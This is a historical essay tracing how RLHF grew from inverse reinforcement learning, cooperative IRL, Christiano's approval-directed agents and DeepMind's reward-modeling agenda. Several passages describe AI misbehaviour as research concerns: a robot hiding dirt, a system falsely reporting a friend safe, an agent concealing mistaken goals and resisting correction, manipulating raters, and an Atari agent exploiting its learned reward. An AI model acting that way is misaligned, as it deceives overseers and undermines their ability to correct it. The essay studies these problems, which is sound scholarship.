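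Ng and Russell gave two uses for the technique in their abstract: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Neither involves dangerous machines. Russell had published on the idea in 1998, two years before Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so the early value-loading writers can't have prompted it. If anything, they borrowed from Ng and Russell. Soares cites their paper as a partial answer to his problem, but objects that a system trained only on what people observe might abandon someone's friend in a dangerous place and report that the friend is safe.

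By 2016, though, Russell's group was using inverse reinforcement learning for the alignment field's purposes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of what it called the value alignment problem and described two flaws in plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that copies a person's reward will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, which rules out teaching the robot.

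"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats value learning as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. In the paper's example, they make paperclips and staples for an office. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

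Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A good teacher will therefore make a slightly worse choice herself if it shows the robot more accurately what she wants. RLHF raters are teachers in this sense, since their choices serve only to train the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that once the teaching is over, the robot should act on its average estimate of θ, so a single reward function is enough at that stage.

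"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" cites 26 works, and the list doesn't fit neatly into either account of RLHF. It includes Bostrom's book, cited for the long-term importance of value alignment, but nothing by Hibbard, Yudkowsky, Dewey or Soares. The paper traces the worry back to a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. It doesn't cite TAMER or any preference-based reinforcement learning, but it does discuss a 2014 model of machine assistance by Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and others, and calls it a special case of its own model. Fern and Tadepalli were two of the three people who introduced the short clips that the 2017 researchers adopted. This overlap is a link to the academic side, though through different work by the same people.

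The funding was just as mixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank DARPA, a Berkeley center for self-driving cars, the US National Science Foundation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell had set up at Berkeley to work on safety. FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) mentions Russell, Evans and Christiano together as grantees working on machines that act in accordance with human values. But Russell had been publishing on inverse reinforcement learning for well over a decade by then, so the technique can't have come from FLI's grant, which at most helped him turn it to a new purpose.

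Citations and grants alone leave some doubt about motive, but one researcher described his own in an interview that predates ChatGPT. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that he had been concerned with how people can communicate their goals to increasingly advanced systems. He described that motivation as "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015." If he was right, researchers of that period had a reason to keep such motives out of their papers.

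He also explained why a system like RLHF might leave the uncertainty out. He thought the inference methods of 2021 could not track a very capable machine's uncertainty about its goals. He saw the games mainly as a tool for analysis, and said building them into current systems would not meaningfully reduce the danger from advanced AI.

MIRI's website hosts slides from a talk in which Hadfield-Menell used the framework to discuss how to build a robot that lets people switch it off. The slides cite the finished paper, so they are evidence of contact with MIRI but not of where the idea began. Christiano was at Berkeley in the same period, so there was also contact with RLHF's future authors. By 2018, the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covered the cooperative game and the 2017 method under one heading, reward learning. Yet Christiano and his co-authors took no part of their algorithm from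 the game. The value-learning work seems to have given RLHF reasons for learning a reward from people, but little of the technique for doing it.

### The citations, work by work

The value-learning papers were read mostly within the alignment field. Three technical papers from near the start of RLHF show how much of that work spread beyond it: the paper on the cooperative game, the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which set out DeepMind's program for learning rewards from users.

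| Earlier work | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Leike and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, 2001 | Not cited | Not cited | Absent from the history of the problem |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Not cited | Not cited | Cited for raising the problem |
| Dewey, 2011 | Not cited | Not cited | Cited for formalizing the problem |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Cited for long-term importance | Cited for concerns about misaligned AI | Cited for raising the problem |
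| Soares, 2015 | Not cited | Not cited | Probably cited, for defining problems |

The last entry is only probable because Soares wrote two reports alone that year, though this one fits the sentence better.

Every citation in the table is about why the problem matters or how to state it, and none is for a method of collecting feedback, fitting a reward or training an agent. The clearest example is the 2018 paper, in which Leike and colleagues credit Dewey with the first formal treatment of the alignment problem. Two paragraphs later, when they list ways for a user to give feedback, they cite Knox and Stone, Fürnkranz's group and Akrour's group. They evidently knew both literatures and used them for different things.

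Bostrom is the only one of the five whom all three groups cite, though not always as an endorsement. Amodei, Olah and colleagues cite his book in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as an example of the extreme scenarios they would rather leave aside, because discussing them can become needlessly speculative. Later in the paper, they suggest giving an agent a probability distribution over reward functions to discourage it from making large changes that people might dislike. This is very close to Dewey's idea, but they don't cite him for it. They may have absorbed it from the people around them, or arrived at it through ordinary statistics, where putting a distribution over an unknown quantity is standard practice.

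Hibbard is the hardest case for anyone who infers descent from resemblance, because his proposal came closer to RLHF than any of the others, yet the 2017 paper doesn't cite him. In 2018 Leike and colleagues named three earlier technical treatments of the alignment problem, including Wiener's, but left out Hibbard's column, which would have fitted well there. Yudkowsky and Soares had both attacked his proposal in print, so anyone who learned of it from them would have seen it presented as a mistake. It seems more likely that the 2017 researchers arrived at the arrangement separately, as the TAMER and preference-learning groups had arrived at parts of it, than that they revived a plan MIRI had spent years criticizing.

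Two items from 2014 in Soares's references are better leads. One is a blog post in which Christiano tried to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. The other is a MIRI note by Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon about agents that are unsure which utility function is the true one. A Nisan Stiennon is also the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on training a language model to summarize from human feedback, and the name is rare enough that he is almost certainly the same person.

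## Paul Christiano's path from MIRI workshops to OpenAI

Christiano wrote his 2014 post on enlightened judgment during a period of several years when he was trying to say exactly what a very capable machine should aim for. By 2017 he was first author of the paper that established RLHF. Nobody else has such clear ties to both MIRI and the 2017 experiments, and almost every step between them is documented. The documents tie him closely to the value-loading problem, but they also show that by about 2015 he had decided that much of what MIRI was studying might be unnecessary.

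### Logic at MIRI

In November 2012, Christiano joined a week-long workshop at MIRI, which was still called the Singularity Institute. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano, of UC Berkeley, wrote the resulting paper with Yudkowsky and two people from Google, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

The workshop dealt with a machine that rewrites its own code. Before adopting a new version of itself, the machine should have grounds to trust that version's reasoning. But a theorem by Martin Löb implies that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound, so each new version would have to rely on less mathematics than the one before.

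Christiano's idea was to use probabilities where proof is impossible. Alfred Tarski had shown that a mathematical language can't define truth for its own sentences, but a system might still hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. For any sentence φ, the system should satisfy

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

A system that gives φ a probability between a and b is certain that the probability lies in that range. This seems to fail for the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is true if the system gives it 29% and false if the system gives it 30%. The solution is to let the system know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. It gives the sentence 30% and is certain that this figure lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but is unsure whether it is below 30%.

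Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) credits Christiano with bringing the central idea to the workshop. The group then spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work, and found a promising one the day after the workshop was due to end. Their proof showed that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them. One commenter seems to have supplied a textbook reference for the theorem behind the proof. Another commenter thanks this person as Nisan, probably the Nisan Stiennon who co-wrote the 2020 summarization paper.

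Christiano's collaboration with MIRI continued. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked MIRI's staff what Christiano was doing. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), they said he was still developing the workshop result, had just given a talk on it at Harvard, and was writing a journal article. In 2014 he and Yudkowsky again wrote a paper together, with four others, about programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other's code.

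None of this work was about human values. A machine built only to make paper clips would have just as much trouble trusting its next version. The workshops are excellent evidence that Christiano knew MIRI's people and ideas well, but they don't connect him to value loading. His blog is a better source for that connection.

### A goal defined by mathematics

Seven months before the workshop, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had tried to define a goal for a powerful machine. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. In Christiano's version, which Bostrom later discussed in *Superintelligence*, a simulated person thinks until further thought would change little, and the machine's goal is whatever that person would conclude. Nobody could run the simulation, so the machine would have to act on its best guesses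 about the outcome.

Christiano didn't think the proposal solved the problem. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. Bostrom's use of the idea ties Christiano to the value-loading problem much more firmly than the 2017 paper's citation of the book in its introduction does. The proposal also came before the first workshop, so the workshops can't have started his interest in the problem, although it may well have come from earlier reading or conversations with the same people.

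The 2012 proposal is not a source for the *method* of RLHF, because no actual person rates anything in it and the machine doesn't train on feedback.

### From whole futures to single actions

Late in 2014 Christiano suggested something much more modest, which he called an approval-directed agent. He imagined a person, Hugh, overseeing a machine, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the one with the highest expected rating:

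action = argmax over a of E[Hugh's rating of a]

Arthur doesn't pursue any particular state of the world. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but has no hidden goal to protect from correction. Christiano contrasted Arthur with a machine given slightly wrong goals, which would have a reason to conceal the mistake.

Christiano presented the idea as a more practical relative of indirect normativity. Judging a single action is far easier than judging outcomes, which might require an overseer to evaluate the whole future of the universe. About a year later, he gave an example in *Abstract approval-direction*, a post on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to start. A machine must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the machine knows, not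 where the diamond actually is.

Hugh's ratings have to express how much worse one action is than another, as well as which is best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995 in either case (invented numbers), driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

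Arthur's rule is close to TAMER's, which also chose actions by immediate approval. Knox and Stone wanted fast learning, whereas Christiano wanted to avoid building a machine with long-term goals of its own. This looks like another case of people reaching similar designs while working on different problems, though the similarity doesn't rule out that Christiano had heard of their work.

### The turn to human ratings

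The 2014 proposal left open how Arthur would know what Hugh approves of. Christiano considered having Arthur understand the question in ordinary language, work from a mathematical definition of approval, or learn from examples Hugh had labeled. He was least comfortable with learning from examples, and did not want to rely on it when the stakes were high.

A year later, in "Abstract approval-direction," Christiano preferred learning from labeled examples, which he called a huge change that raised a host of new issues. The overseer's judgment would now come from real people, perhaps working with AI assistants for a week, rather than from endless hypothetical thought, and the machine would train on their actual decisions. With this change, he moved from specifying values to training on human evaluations.

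Christiano accepted that the change brought back an old danger. A machine that trains on a person's ratings may find actions that distort her judgment as soon as she looks at them. He wrote that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker. This danger is close to Yudkowsky's objection to the reward button, so Christiano evidently knew the argument and went ahead anyway.

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* has the details. Christiano proposed two learning programs, A and B, and a human operator:

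1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system simply takes it.
2. In the remaining 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action.
3. If B objects, the operator scores the proposal +1 or −1 and scores the challenge in the same way. Both programs train on their scores, and A tries again.

If A makes 10,000 proposals in a day, about 100 reach B, and the operator sees only those that B challenges. She can consult more copies of the system, which work by the same rules, to help her judge them. Christiano hoped this help would let her evaluate proposals as if she were as clever as the machine making them.

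He stressed that this "corresponds to some code we could literally write today", which he thought unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI improves. He also expected it to perform poorly. For example, it is easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to make it explain to a person why one particular motor command was right. The 2017 experiments avoided this difficulty by showing people clips of the resulting behavior.

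By about 2015, Christiano had the idea of training a machine on human evaluations of a small share of its behavior. He didn't yet have comparisons between clips or a separate reward model. The next document gets much closer to the reward model.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Two of Christiano's future co-authors had already argued with MIRI in person. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt took part in the October 2013 conversation because, as Karnofsky explained, they kept telling him that MIRI's strategy was bad. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the ground up. Amodei doubted that using perception software nobody fully understood would necessarily make a machine dangerous. Yudkowsky had said earlier that he didn't know of any technique for making a powerful machine "built of arbitrary stuff" safe, and he thought it too optimistic to count on finding one.

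In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Three of the six were at Google Brain, one was at OpenAI, Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Christiano was still at Berkeley. They described five problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning. Of these, scalable oversight is the closest to RLHF.

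Suppose a robot cleans an office. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours, but nobody can do that every time the robot practices. Training has to use something quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on visible dirt may learn to hide it. The robot also needs to learn, without asking about every object, that a stray candy wrapper is probably rubbish and a stray phone probably isn't.

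Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only occasionally but still has to do well all the time. Their first suggestion was to train a model to predict the reward (a reward model) and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. They say in a footnote that the discussion "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them, and the URL they give is for Christiano's blog.

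The experiments they proposed resemble those Christiano's group ran in 2017. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts, and then trying Atari games. If the agents could learn from few enough rewards, a person might supply the rewards directly, perhaps for a walking robot. Christiano's group used Atari games and simulated robots, with people supplying the feedback. The 2016 proposal let the agent learn from the score on the Atari screen, but the 2017 group blacked the score out.

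The resemblance is too specific to dismiss as coincidence, and Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. The footnote links the 2016 proposal to Christiano's blog. The basic arrangement of RLHF, in which a learned model stands in for an expensive human judge, can therefore be traced through documents to Christiano, who had been working on value loading since 2012.

But Christiano also knew of at least one academic predecessor by mid-2016, a year before the paper on human preferences. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote, cites Daniel's 2014 robotics paper as a version of the same idea with direct human feedback. It also points out that many existing algorithms already contained something close to a reward predictor, which suggested that the approach was feasible.

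Only one of the 170 references, Daniel's paper, is about training an agent on human ratings. The list doesn't include TAMER, Akrour's papers or Wilson's work on short clips. A year later, the 2017 paper cited 17 works on learning from human feedback or preferences. Christiano seems to have settled on learning a reward from people before he or one of his new co-authors made much use of the literature on comparisons. Leike, who had cited a survey of that literature in 2016, is an obvious candidate for having introduced it, but no document confirms this.

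| When | What the person judges | How the machine gets the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Whole futures, after unlimited simulated thought | A mathematical definition |
| Late 2014 | Single actions, considered at length | Left open |
| About 2015 | A small share of actions, with help from AI | Scores from a real person |
| June 2016 | Some moments or whole attempts | Occasional rewards, with a learned model filling the gaps |
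| June 2017 | Pairs of short clips | Human comparisons, with a learned reward model |

### The "Futurist Community"

Amodei and colleagues cite four works for FHI and five for MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" in their section on related efforts. There they contrast MIRI's more philosophical approach with their own experiments.

The description is polite and somewhat distant, which is a little strange from a group that included Christiano, who had helped write MIRI's logic papers. The section mentions him only as an author of informal posts, and the five works it cites for MIRI don't include the papers he co-wrote. A reader with only this page would take him for an outsider to the futurist community.

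According to the same section, posts by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the paper's authors, inspired parts of the paper. Steinhardt's was a 2015 essay on short-term and long-term challenges in AI safety. Technical papers rarely credit blog posts, and the 2017 paper doesn't credit any.

The acknowledgments show much closer contact than the related-work section suggests. Amodei and colleagues thank 29 people, including Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Toby Ord of FHI, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. They also thank Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, and Herreshoff, Christiano's co-author from the 2012 workshop. But the list also includes Jeff Dean and Quoc Le of Google, and Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Most of those with ties to MIRI, FHI or Open Philanthropy are thanked for "helpful discussions and comments", a phrase too broad to show what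 each person contributed.

David Krueger, Shane Legg and Victoria Krakovna are among the nine people thanked for detailed feedback. Krueger was first author of the workshop paper with Leike and Evans, and Legg became a co-author of the 2017 paper. These names show that the people who would later connect OpenAI, DeepMind and the alignment field already knew each other's work in 2016, but not who persuaded whom.

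An FLI grant mainly funded Christiano, though he did a minority of the work as a contractor for a research nonprofit and at OpenAI. He was therefore working with OpenAI before he finished his doctorate. In a December 2021 interview, Filan introduced Christiano as having completed his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then researched alignment at OpenAI.

### How he remembers the 2017 project

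Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, describes how the project began. By 2015, he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it to produce actions that people rated highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and he already had more elaborate schemes in mind. But those schemes all required a machine to learn from expensive human judgments, and nobody had shown that this was practical.

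Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to and many alignment researchers thought learning from human feedback was impractical. When he joined OpenAI full-time that year, he considered demonstrating it with computer-generated feedback. Amodei, by then his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. Christiano calls the results surprisingly successful.

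By January 2023 ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, and Christiano was defending his work against people who thought it had done harm. He therefore had a reason to describe it as a deliberate first step toward harder safety problems. He may also have been tempted to exaggerate the early doubts, since overcoming skeptics makes the work look more important. In the comments, Habryka recalled that Christiano had once thought RLHF quite unlikely to have as big an effect as it did with ChatGPT, but said he might be misremembering. That complaint is about RLHF's impact and has no bearing on how the project began.

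The older documents support most of the account. Christiano's posts already contained the strategy he says he held in 2015 and his worry that human judgment would fail for very capable machines. The 2016 paper treats the cost of human feedback as an unsolved problem. The 2017 paper reports experiments with both real people and computer-generated answers, which fits the story about Amodei but would also fit if somebody else had made the suggestion.

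Christiano's claim that alignment researchers thought the approach "impractical for boring reasons" has weaker support, because it rests on his memory alone. Their recorded objections were mostly about danger. Christiano mentioned researchers who thought that a machine's incentive to manipulate its raters ruled the approach out. Under another of his posts on Arbital, he noted that Yudkowsky objected to its optimism about robustness. These records don't contradict him, since people may call an idea impractical in conversation and reserve their philosophical objections for print. If he remembers correctly, it counts against crediting the alignment field as a whole with pushing for RLHF, because many of its members expected the basic step to fail.

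His motive is easier to check, because he described it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism, he said he began by asking how to do the most good for the most people. Future populations might be very large, so he looked for events that could permanently change the course of civilization. Besides extinction, the most likely seemed to be a transfer of decisions from people to machines with different goals. This had led him to AI "many years ago", and he examined how the technology worked only afterward.

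That is close to the concern behind the value-loading problem, although he mentions neither Bostrom nor MIRI in his answer. He gave examples of what machines might wrongly pursue, such as profits, visits to a website, or getting people to press a button saying that the AI did well. Christiano, who was first author on the RLHF paper, was therefore worried about the reward button too. He hoped to reduce the danger by giving the person AI assistants and improving both together, which he called iterated amplification.

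### MIRI's problem, or an alternative to MIRI?

Christiano may have carried MIRI's problem into machine learning, or he may have built his approach as an alternative to MIRI's. His posts contain evidence for both readings, partly because "MIRI's problem" can mean two things.

Christiano brought the value-loading problem with him to OpenAI, and his writing shows that he was concerned with more than building better robots. He began in 2012 by trying to define a safe goal for a very powerful machine, and he introduced approval-directed agents as a more realistic way to do what indirect normativity was supposed to do. He shared MIRI's view that a capable machine could have almost any goal and would resist correction if its goal was wrong. "Abstract approval-direction" links one remaining difficulty, how to tell a machine who "the user" is, to several topics on MIRI's agenda.

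If MIRI's problem means its research on ideal reasoners, the alternative reading is much better supported. Christiano wrote in the same post that MIRI's agenda represented a set of philosophical questions about rational agency, and that approval-directed agents could potentially avoid all of them. Their designers wouldn't have to choose a theory of decision-making, decide how to represent values, or settle how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If the machine's provisional answers to these questions led to repugnant conclusions, the overseer would disapprove, and the machine wouldn't act on them.

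Christiano had worked with Yudkowsky on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, so he was denying that research he had helped produce was necessary. He called the hope that a theory of rational agency would itself yield safe and effective algorithms a "long shot". He allowed that a theory of machines built from approval-directed parts might narrow the gap between his approach and MIRI's.

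The two sides also disagreed about whom to work with. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to some unrelated AI project just before it destroyed the world. Christiano was more willing to influence the existing field. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he favored bringing in more talented researchers and thought a safety-minded funder could probably reduce the risk from AI even if some of its money sped up progress. This view fits his later move to OpenAI much better than Yudkowsky's does.

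The disagreement continued after RLHF worked. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) records that MIRI thought his proposals merely obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while Christiano wasn't yet convinced that such a core existed. He wanted safe systems that could compete with unsafe ones, whereas MIRI was more willing to settle for a machine with very narrow abilities. He said their debates about why systems like current ones should be so hard to align had made little progress. In 2019 neither side had a commercial success to claim or disown, so the conversation is better evidence than anything either wrote after ChatGPT.

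Together, the documents make it likely that the value-loading problem influenced Christiano's motive for RLHF. MIRI influenced his method mostly by giving him an agenda to argue against. It is less clear whether he needed that argument, because Amodei and Steinhardt had reached similar doubts by 2013, and anyone who wanted to use modern machine learning would probably have looked for a way around questions that MIRI couldn't yet answer.

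The 2017 paper used only part of Christiano's own design. The experiments had no AI assistants to help the raters and no second program to challenge the first. The agent was also trained to maximize total predicted reward over time, the kind of goal-directed behavior that Christiano had invented approval-directed agents to avoid.

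## Jan Leike, Shane Legg and DeepMind's reward-modeling agenda

Christiano's history covers only part of the 2017 collaboration, because three of the paper's six authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, worked at DeepMind. A year later, the same three and three new co-authors published a plan for aligning AI systems through learned rewards, in which they traced the problem back to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Dewey. This attribution suggests descent but doesn't establish it, because they wrote it after the method already worked, and researchers who sketch the history of their own field can easily credit earlier work that didn't influence them.

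### Leike's route to DeepMind

Leike did his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI. This imaginary agent considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) showed that AIXI can perform badly because of its starting beliefs. If it begins almost certain that leaving some routine means zero reward forever, it may never leave the routine, and so never learn that it was wrong.

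Leike's thesis takes rewards as given, and he even recommended video games as a benchmark because they come with a score. Seven months later he co-authored a paper whose experiments hid that score from the agent and used paid contractors' comparisons of video clips instead.

Leike's acknowledgments show that he belonged to the alignment field's social circle. He thanked MIRI for enabling him to run research workshops, and listed MIRI, FHI and DeepMind among those that had supported his travel. He also thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and of Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's blog. One of them, Daniel Filan, later interviewed Christiano and Hadfield-Menell. Acknowledgments rarely mention reading, so this is better evidence than a list of names, though it doesn't show which ideas Leike took from it.

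Leike also wrote *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) with two MIRI researchers, Taylor and Fallenstein. The paper is about agents that try to predict one another. Such an agent can learn what the others do if it ga​ve their actual behavior some probability at the start, which is the "grain of truth." Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each considers only opponents who cooperate until a certain round or until they are betrayed, and then never cooperate again. The best reply to such opponents is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider opponents who copy the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider, so a grain of truth is no longer guaranteed.

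The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some number p. A program can consult the oracle about itself, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random with equal odds, so that the program outputs 1 half the time. An expanded version of the 2016 paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), gives a proof for the original form of the problem, which the earlier paper had not fully formulated or proved.

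Reflective oracles came from two 2015 papers by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, and they resemble the way Christiano had handled self-referring sentences at MIRI's 2012 workshop. So Leike was building on Christiano's MIRI work before the two published anything together on human feedback. Leike named his source and reused the construction, so the idea was clearly transmitted, but it has nothing to do with human values. The agents in Leike's paper receive their rewards ready-made, and their difficulty is predicting each other.

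By October 2016 Leike was at FHI. In *AIXIjs*, a master's thesis that Leike supervised with Hutter, Aslanides (2017) gives Leike's affiliation as FHI and thanks him for getting up early for calls to Australia. Wikipedia's *Jan Leike* gives the length of his fellowship there as six months, and the interviewer Rob Wiblin calls it brief. It was probably more important than its length suggests, because the 2016 workshop paper on agents that pay to see their reward, the earliest sign that he knew the academic literature on human feedback, carries his FHI affiliation. FHI may have helped pass on the universities' method as well as its own worries, although Krueger, the paper's first author, could just as well have supplied the references to that literature from Montreal.

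Leike spent four years at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*), so he arrived at DeepMind around the start of 2017, only months before the paper on human preferences came out. He must have already had most of his reasons for doing the work when he arrived. He remained a research associate at FHI while at DeepMind.

Leike's later moves are relevant to RLHF's adoption but can't have influenced the 2017 method. By 2019 he was leading DeepMind's agent alignment team, according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). At OpenAI he became head of alignment and, in 2023, a leader of its Superalignment project. He joined Anthropic in May 2024. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a short biography, credits him with work on ChatGPT and with having "prototyped" RLHF at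 DeepMind. The second claim is fair, but the biography leaves out OpenAI's share of the prototype.

### Legg and Hutter's other students

Legg had the same supervisor eight years earlier. *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a notice from the Swiss university USI of his thesis defense in June 2008, names Hutter as his research adviser and AIXI as his subject. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind.

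The evidence for Legg's early tie to the Singularity Institute is much thinner. One copy of Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg* mentions a $10,000 prize for his thesis from the institute's Canadian arm, and traces the report to the introduction of an email interview on a self-published blog. A March 2026 copy presents the prize as fact, without the caution about the blog. The story may well be true, but a prize for a finished thesis can't have shaped the thesis, and it shows only that somebody at the institute admired Legg's work.

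According to another familiar story, Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through a Singularity Institute conference in 2010, and Thiel then put money into DeepMind. If so, the institute's social circle helped create one of the two companies behind the 2017 paper. That matters to whether the paper would have existed without the institute, since the collaboration required DeepMind. But the meeting is not evidence that anyone there learned about value loading.

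Legg's position at DeepMind matters more. A 2017 article cited in the same *Shane Legg* entry describes leading the company's AI safety work, deciding where it should focus and supervising recruitment as large parts of his job. Legg, a safety-minded founder who had studied AIXI under Hutter, had obvious reasons to hire Leike, a safety-minded student of Hutter's. They did not need an introduction from MIRI or FHI, and DeepMind had already supported Leike's travel while he was a student.

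In the conclusion of his thesis, Leike lists value learning first among the safety topics for which the theory of general reinforcement learning had served as a starting point, and he cites Dewey for it. Dewey had built on the kind of theory that Hutter, Leike's supervisor in Canberra, taught. Leike could therefore have learned about value learning as an application of Hutter's work, without hearing of it from anyone at MIRI.

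### The 2018 agenda

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" asks how to create agents that behave as their users intend. Leike and colleagues keep the basic design of the 2017 system, which trains an agent on a learned reward. They consider only one agent and one user, and leave to others the questions of whose preferences a machine should follow and how to combine the preferences of different people. This makes their problem much smaller than Bostrom's, which concerned the values a machine should have if it came to decide the future.

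The plan assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues reason that most people understand what others want, and that machine learning already handles fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The plan also assumes that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They concede that this can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds if the user also demands an explanation.

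Yudkowsky's old objection to learning from labeled examples applies to the assumption about intentions. Leike and colleagues give a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should. If H is not empty, then a reward given every few steps only when the agent's history so far is in H will make the best policy a well-behaved one. This is correct, but Yudkowsky could have accepted it, because the proof doesn't help a machine pick the right reward function out of all those that fit the examples. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it is an open question whether a reward model of realistic size can learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data.

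In a follow-up to the 2017 work, which ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists with authors from both DeepMind and OpenAI, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new Atari agent on it. The agent's predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. Across nine games, the learned reward tracked the real one well in some, such as Beamrider and Hero, and badly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye. Leike and colleagues call such exploitation of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

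Some work is too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. For this they propose recursive reward modeling, in which each trained agent helps the user to evaluate the next:

1. The user trains an agent, A₁, on a task that people can judge, such as summarizing a plot or checking the grammar of a text.
2. A₁ helps the user to judge a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, such as writing a fantasy novel. The user reads the summaries and checks instead of the whole book.
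3. A₂, or an agent trained in the same way, helps with a task that is harder still.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" compares recursive reward modeling to a company where managers judge only the people who report to them, and also to formulas in logic. Ordinary reward modeling is like finding an x that passes the user's check, ∃x φ(x). Adding one level of recursion is like ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). For a novel, this roughly means finding one that survives every criticism the AI assistant can raise. Each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀, and mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about in this form.

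Errors might build up along the chain. If each level preserved 95% of what the user wanted (an invented figure), ten levels would preserve only about 60%. Leike and colleagues hope, but don't claim to know, that assistants can catch each other's mistakes and keep errors from growing.

### Whom they credited for what

Leike and colleagues cite a 2015 review of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to support their assumption about intentions. They support the claim that judging is easier with a 2018 OpenAI paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, which proposed that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. They describe recursive reward modeling as a form of Christiano's iterated amplification.

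| Part of the agenda | Cited work on alignment | Cited work in machine learning and computer science |
|---|---|---|
| The problem itself | Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Dewey, Hadfield-Menell's group | Standard theory of reinforcement learning |
| Machines can learn intentions | None | LeCun, Bengio and Hinton |
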